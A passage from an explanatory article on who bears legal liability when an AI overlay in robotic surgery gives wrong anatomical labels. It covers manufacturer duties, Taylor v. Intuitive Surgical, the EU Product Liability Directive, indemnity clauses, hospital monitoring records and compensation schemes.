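| Credentialing | The hospital authorised a surgeon who couldn't identify the ducts unaided |
| Monitoring | Errors doubled, but nobody was checking the labels |

The patient would still have to prove that the monitoring failure caused the injury. If errors doubled in January and the injury happened in February, the hospital could argue that even good monitoring would probably have caught the change too late, since a control chart may need six months or more to detect it. That argument would be much weaker if the injury happened that December.

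### What a manufacturer can be liable for

Manufacturers can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn of known limits. An overlay that is wrong 5% of the time isn't necessarily defective, because no overlay is always right. In many American states, the patient has to show that a safer design was feasible. A screen that distinguishes "nothing found" from "unable to tell" might qualify.

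American law limits claims against manufacturers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court also blocked many state-law claims about devices that had passed premarket approval. But most surgical robots are cleared through 510(k), and the Court allowed claims about a device cleared that way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Even so, AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes vendors' liability risk as limited and doctors as the usual target of negligence claims.

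### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The best-known ruling on who must be warned about a surgical robot involved a da Vinci, which gave no advice. In September 2008, Scott Bildsten used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision.

Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It recommended choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and operating with them in a steep head-down position. The patient, Taylor, had an index of 39 and had undergone three such operations. His surgeon, Bildsten, didn't use the recommended position because of Taylor's weight. Taylor suffered a torn rectal wall, followed by respiratory failure, infection and lasting incontinence. He died about four years later.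 Bildsten, his practice and the hospital settled. A jury then cleared Intuitive, finding that it had warned Bildsten adequately.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn Harrison, the hospital that bought the robot. Warning the surgeon did not fulfill this duty, because the surgeon is an intermediary only between the manufacturer and the patient. Harrison needed the warnings to decide who could use the robot. It had required surgeons to complete two supervised operations, while other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence only after 150 to 250 operations.

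The court also ruled that strict liability governs the adequacy of such warnings, so the family wouldn't have to prove that Intuitive had been careless. Justice Madsen agreed on both points but dissented, arguing that only the hospital could enforce a duty owed to it.

Manufacturers' lawyers criticized the ruling. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called it an "unwarranted expansion" of the duty, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

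The same reasoning applies at least as well to advice as to instruments. A hospital can't set limits on an overlay unless it knows which patients the manufacturer excluded and what errors the manufacturer found. If an update introduces a new kind of error, the committee needs more than a message on the surgeon's console. But a warning also burdens the hospital. Once its staff know that an overlay fails in inflamed tissue, they will find it hard to explain why surgeons kept using it there.

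The ruling also leaves manufacturers a defence. The court allowed the jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence, after such specific warnings, had relieved Intuitive of liability. A company could warn surgeons never to rely on its overlay alone and then blame any surgeon who did. But this defence fails if the manufacturer foresaw that users would ignore the warning. A patient's lawyer could cite the research on automation bias, which makes over-reliance easy to foresee.

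### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and lists software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so robots already in hospitals generally stay under the old rules.

A patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Several provisions matter for advice:

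- **Evidence:** If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.
- **Updates:** A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if its own later update caused the defect.
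- **Other people's mistakes:** A surgeon's error doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient if a defect also contributed.

The last rule would help a patient whose surgeon followed a wrong label, because the manufacturer couldn't defeat the claim by arguing that the surgeon made the final decision.

A manufacturer might argue that wrong advice is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad health advice didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The argument looks weaker for an overlay, because the software's purpose is to produce the label.

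The directive doesn't make hospitals or surgeons strictly liable for treatment. Claims against them still depend on national negligence law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. But a hospital that substantially modifies an overlay could take on the manufacturer's liability.

If a country misses the deadline, its patients can't simply rely on the directive against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a patient might have a claim against the state. A hospital or patient therefore needs to check the national statute as well as the directive. England still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is uncertain whether software sold on its own counts as a product under that Act.

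### Indemnity clauses

Hashimoto and colleagues point out that companies supplying AI to hospitals may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to shift risk. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Either party can make this promise, so a hospital might have promised to pay the vendor's costs.

A cap on the vendor's liability can matter more than its promise to reimburse the hospital. Suppose a faulty update is the sole cause of an injury, the hospital pays the patient $3 million, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's software fees of $100,000. The hospital or its insurer would bear the other $2.9 million. The contract doesn't bind the patient, who could have sued the vendor directly, and the new European directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to injured people by contract.

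The exceptions to a vendor's promise to cover injuries need equal care. A vendor might cover injuries only if surgeons follow its instructions, which require them to verify every label. A surgeon misled by the overlay would arguably have broken that rule, so the vendor could refuse to cover the injury. A hospital could ask the vendor to cover defects, undisclosed errors and unannounced updates, and accept responsibility for its own failures in training and monitoring. It should also check with its insurer before signing, because some policies exclude liabilities that a hospital takes on by contract.

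### Whether monitoring records protect a hospital

Good records can help either the hospital or the patient's lawyer in court, depending on how the hospital responded to what was recorded. Suppose a control chart signals on 3 March that an overlay has become less accurate. If the safety officer suspends it that day, the log is good evidence of care. But if the committee puts the matter off until its next quarterly meeting and a patient is injured on 20 April, the patient's lawyer can use the log to prove that the hospital knew about the problem before the injury.

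Evidence that an organization knew its tool was often wrong and kept using it could be damaging in court. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer. Families allege that the company kept using an algorithm in decisions about care after a hospital stay, despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a guide.

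Keeping no records isn't a safe alternative, because failing to monitor can itself be negligent.

Error rates can help the surgeon too. In the Brown University experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. A hospital that monitors its overlay could give jurors a locally measured error rate instead of the manufacturer's. But a very low error rate might hurt a surgeon who had rejected correct advice.

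A judge may keep poorly organised records from the jury. In the Taylor case, after an Intuitive representative called Harrison's robotic programme very successful, the family offered a list of 233 robotic operations there, with notes on complications. The trial judge excluded the list as confusing and prejudicial, and the Supreme Court agreed. No expert had explained the notes, so jurors couldn't have told minor complications from serious ones.

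The safest practice is to record what the hospital did about each signal, who decided and why. Continuing to use the overlay can be reasonable if, for example, reviewers checked 30 more cases and found that the signal was a false alarm. Doing nothing after a signal, with no explanation, is much harder to defend.

### Who should pay

One view is that the surgeon should be responsible for any injury, even when the robot's advice contributed to it. The patient then knows whom to hold responsible, and the surgeon, as the last person able to prevent the injury, has a strong reason to check the advice. In six focus groups that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 18 European and American surgeons agreed that they remain responsible when they use AI, though they also raised the hospital's governance and the manufacturer's liability.

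The main objection is that the surgeon would take the blame for a system they couldn't inspect. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the *iRobotSurgeon* survey, a third of respondents blamed the surgeon most even when the robot had made every decision in the operation. Surgeons may also have little choice about using the software. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports that American researchers warn of growing pressure on doctors to rely on AI before the law is ready.

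Under negligence law, a surgeon who reasonably followed wrong advice isn't liable. But if nobody else is liable either, the injured patient gets no compensation.

Others would hold each party liable for harm it could have prevented. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen whose policy divides responsibility this way. Developers are responsible for proven design flaws, inadequate training data and known errors they failed to fix. The hospital is responsible for deployment, staff training and audit logs. Clinicians are responsible for the final decision, including harm that results from overriding a correct recommendation. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes standard "Robo-Terms" for surgical robots, modelled on the trade terms that determine whether a buyer or seller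 bears a risk during shipping.

This is the fairest division when the cause is clear. When it isn't, the patient may have to sue three defendants who blame one another, as could happen over the mislabelled lung tissue. The Shenzhen rule on overrides may also lead clinicians to stop rejecting doubtful advice, because they know that rejecting correct advice makes them liable.

A third option is for the hospital to compensate the patient first and then recover money from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. The hospital chose the advice function, holds its log and can switch it off. Unlike the patient, it also has a contract with the vendor. Washington's courts used a similar argument about incentives when they made hospitals responsible for the competence of their medical staff. For advice given during surgery, having the hospital pay first looks like the most practical arrangement, but only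 if the contract lets it recover its costs. Otherwise, a small hospital could pay for defects it had no means of finding, while the manufacturer would have little financial reason to fix them.

A no-fault fund would compensate patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand already does this for injuries caused by treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. Surgeons might report wrong advice more openly if a report couldn't lead to a lawsuit. But manufacturers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent errors unless their contributions to the fund rose with the number of injuries. If the fund covered only AI, its administrators would also have to decide which injuries the advice had caused, which would be difficult because surgeons also injure bile ducts without software that labels them.
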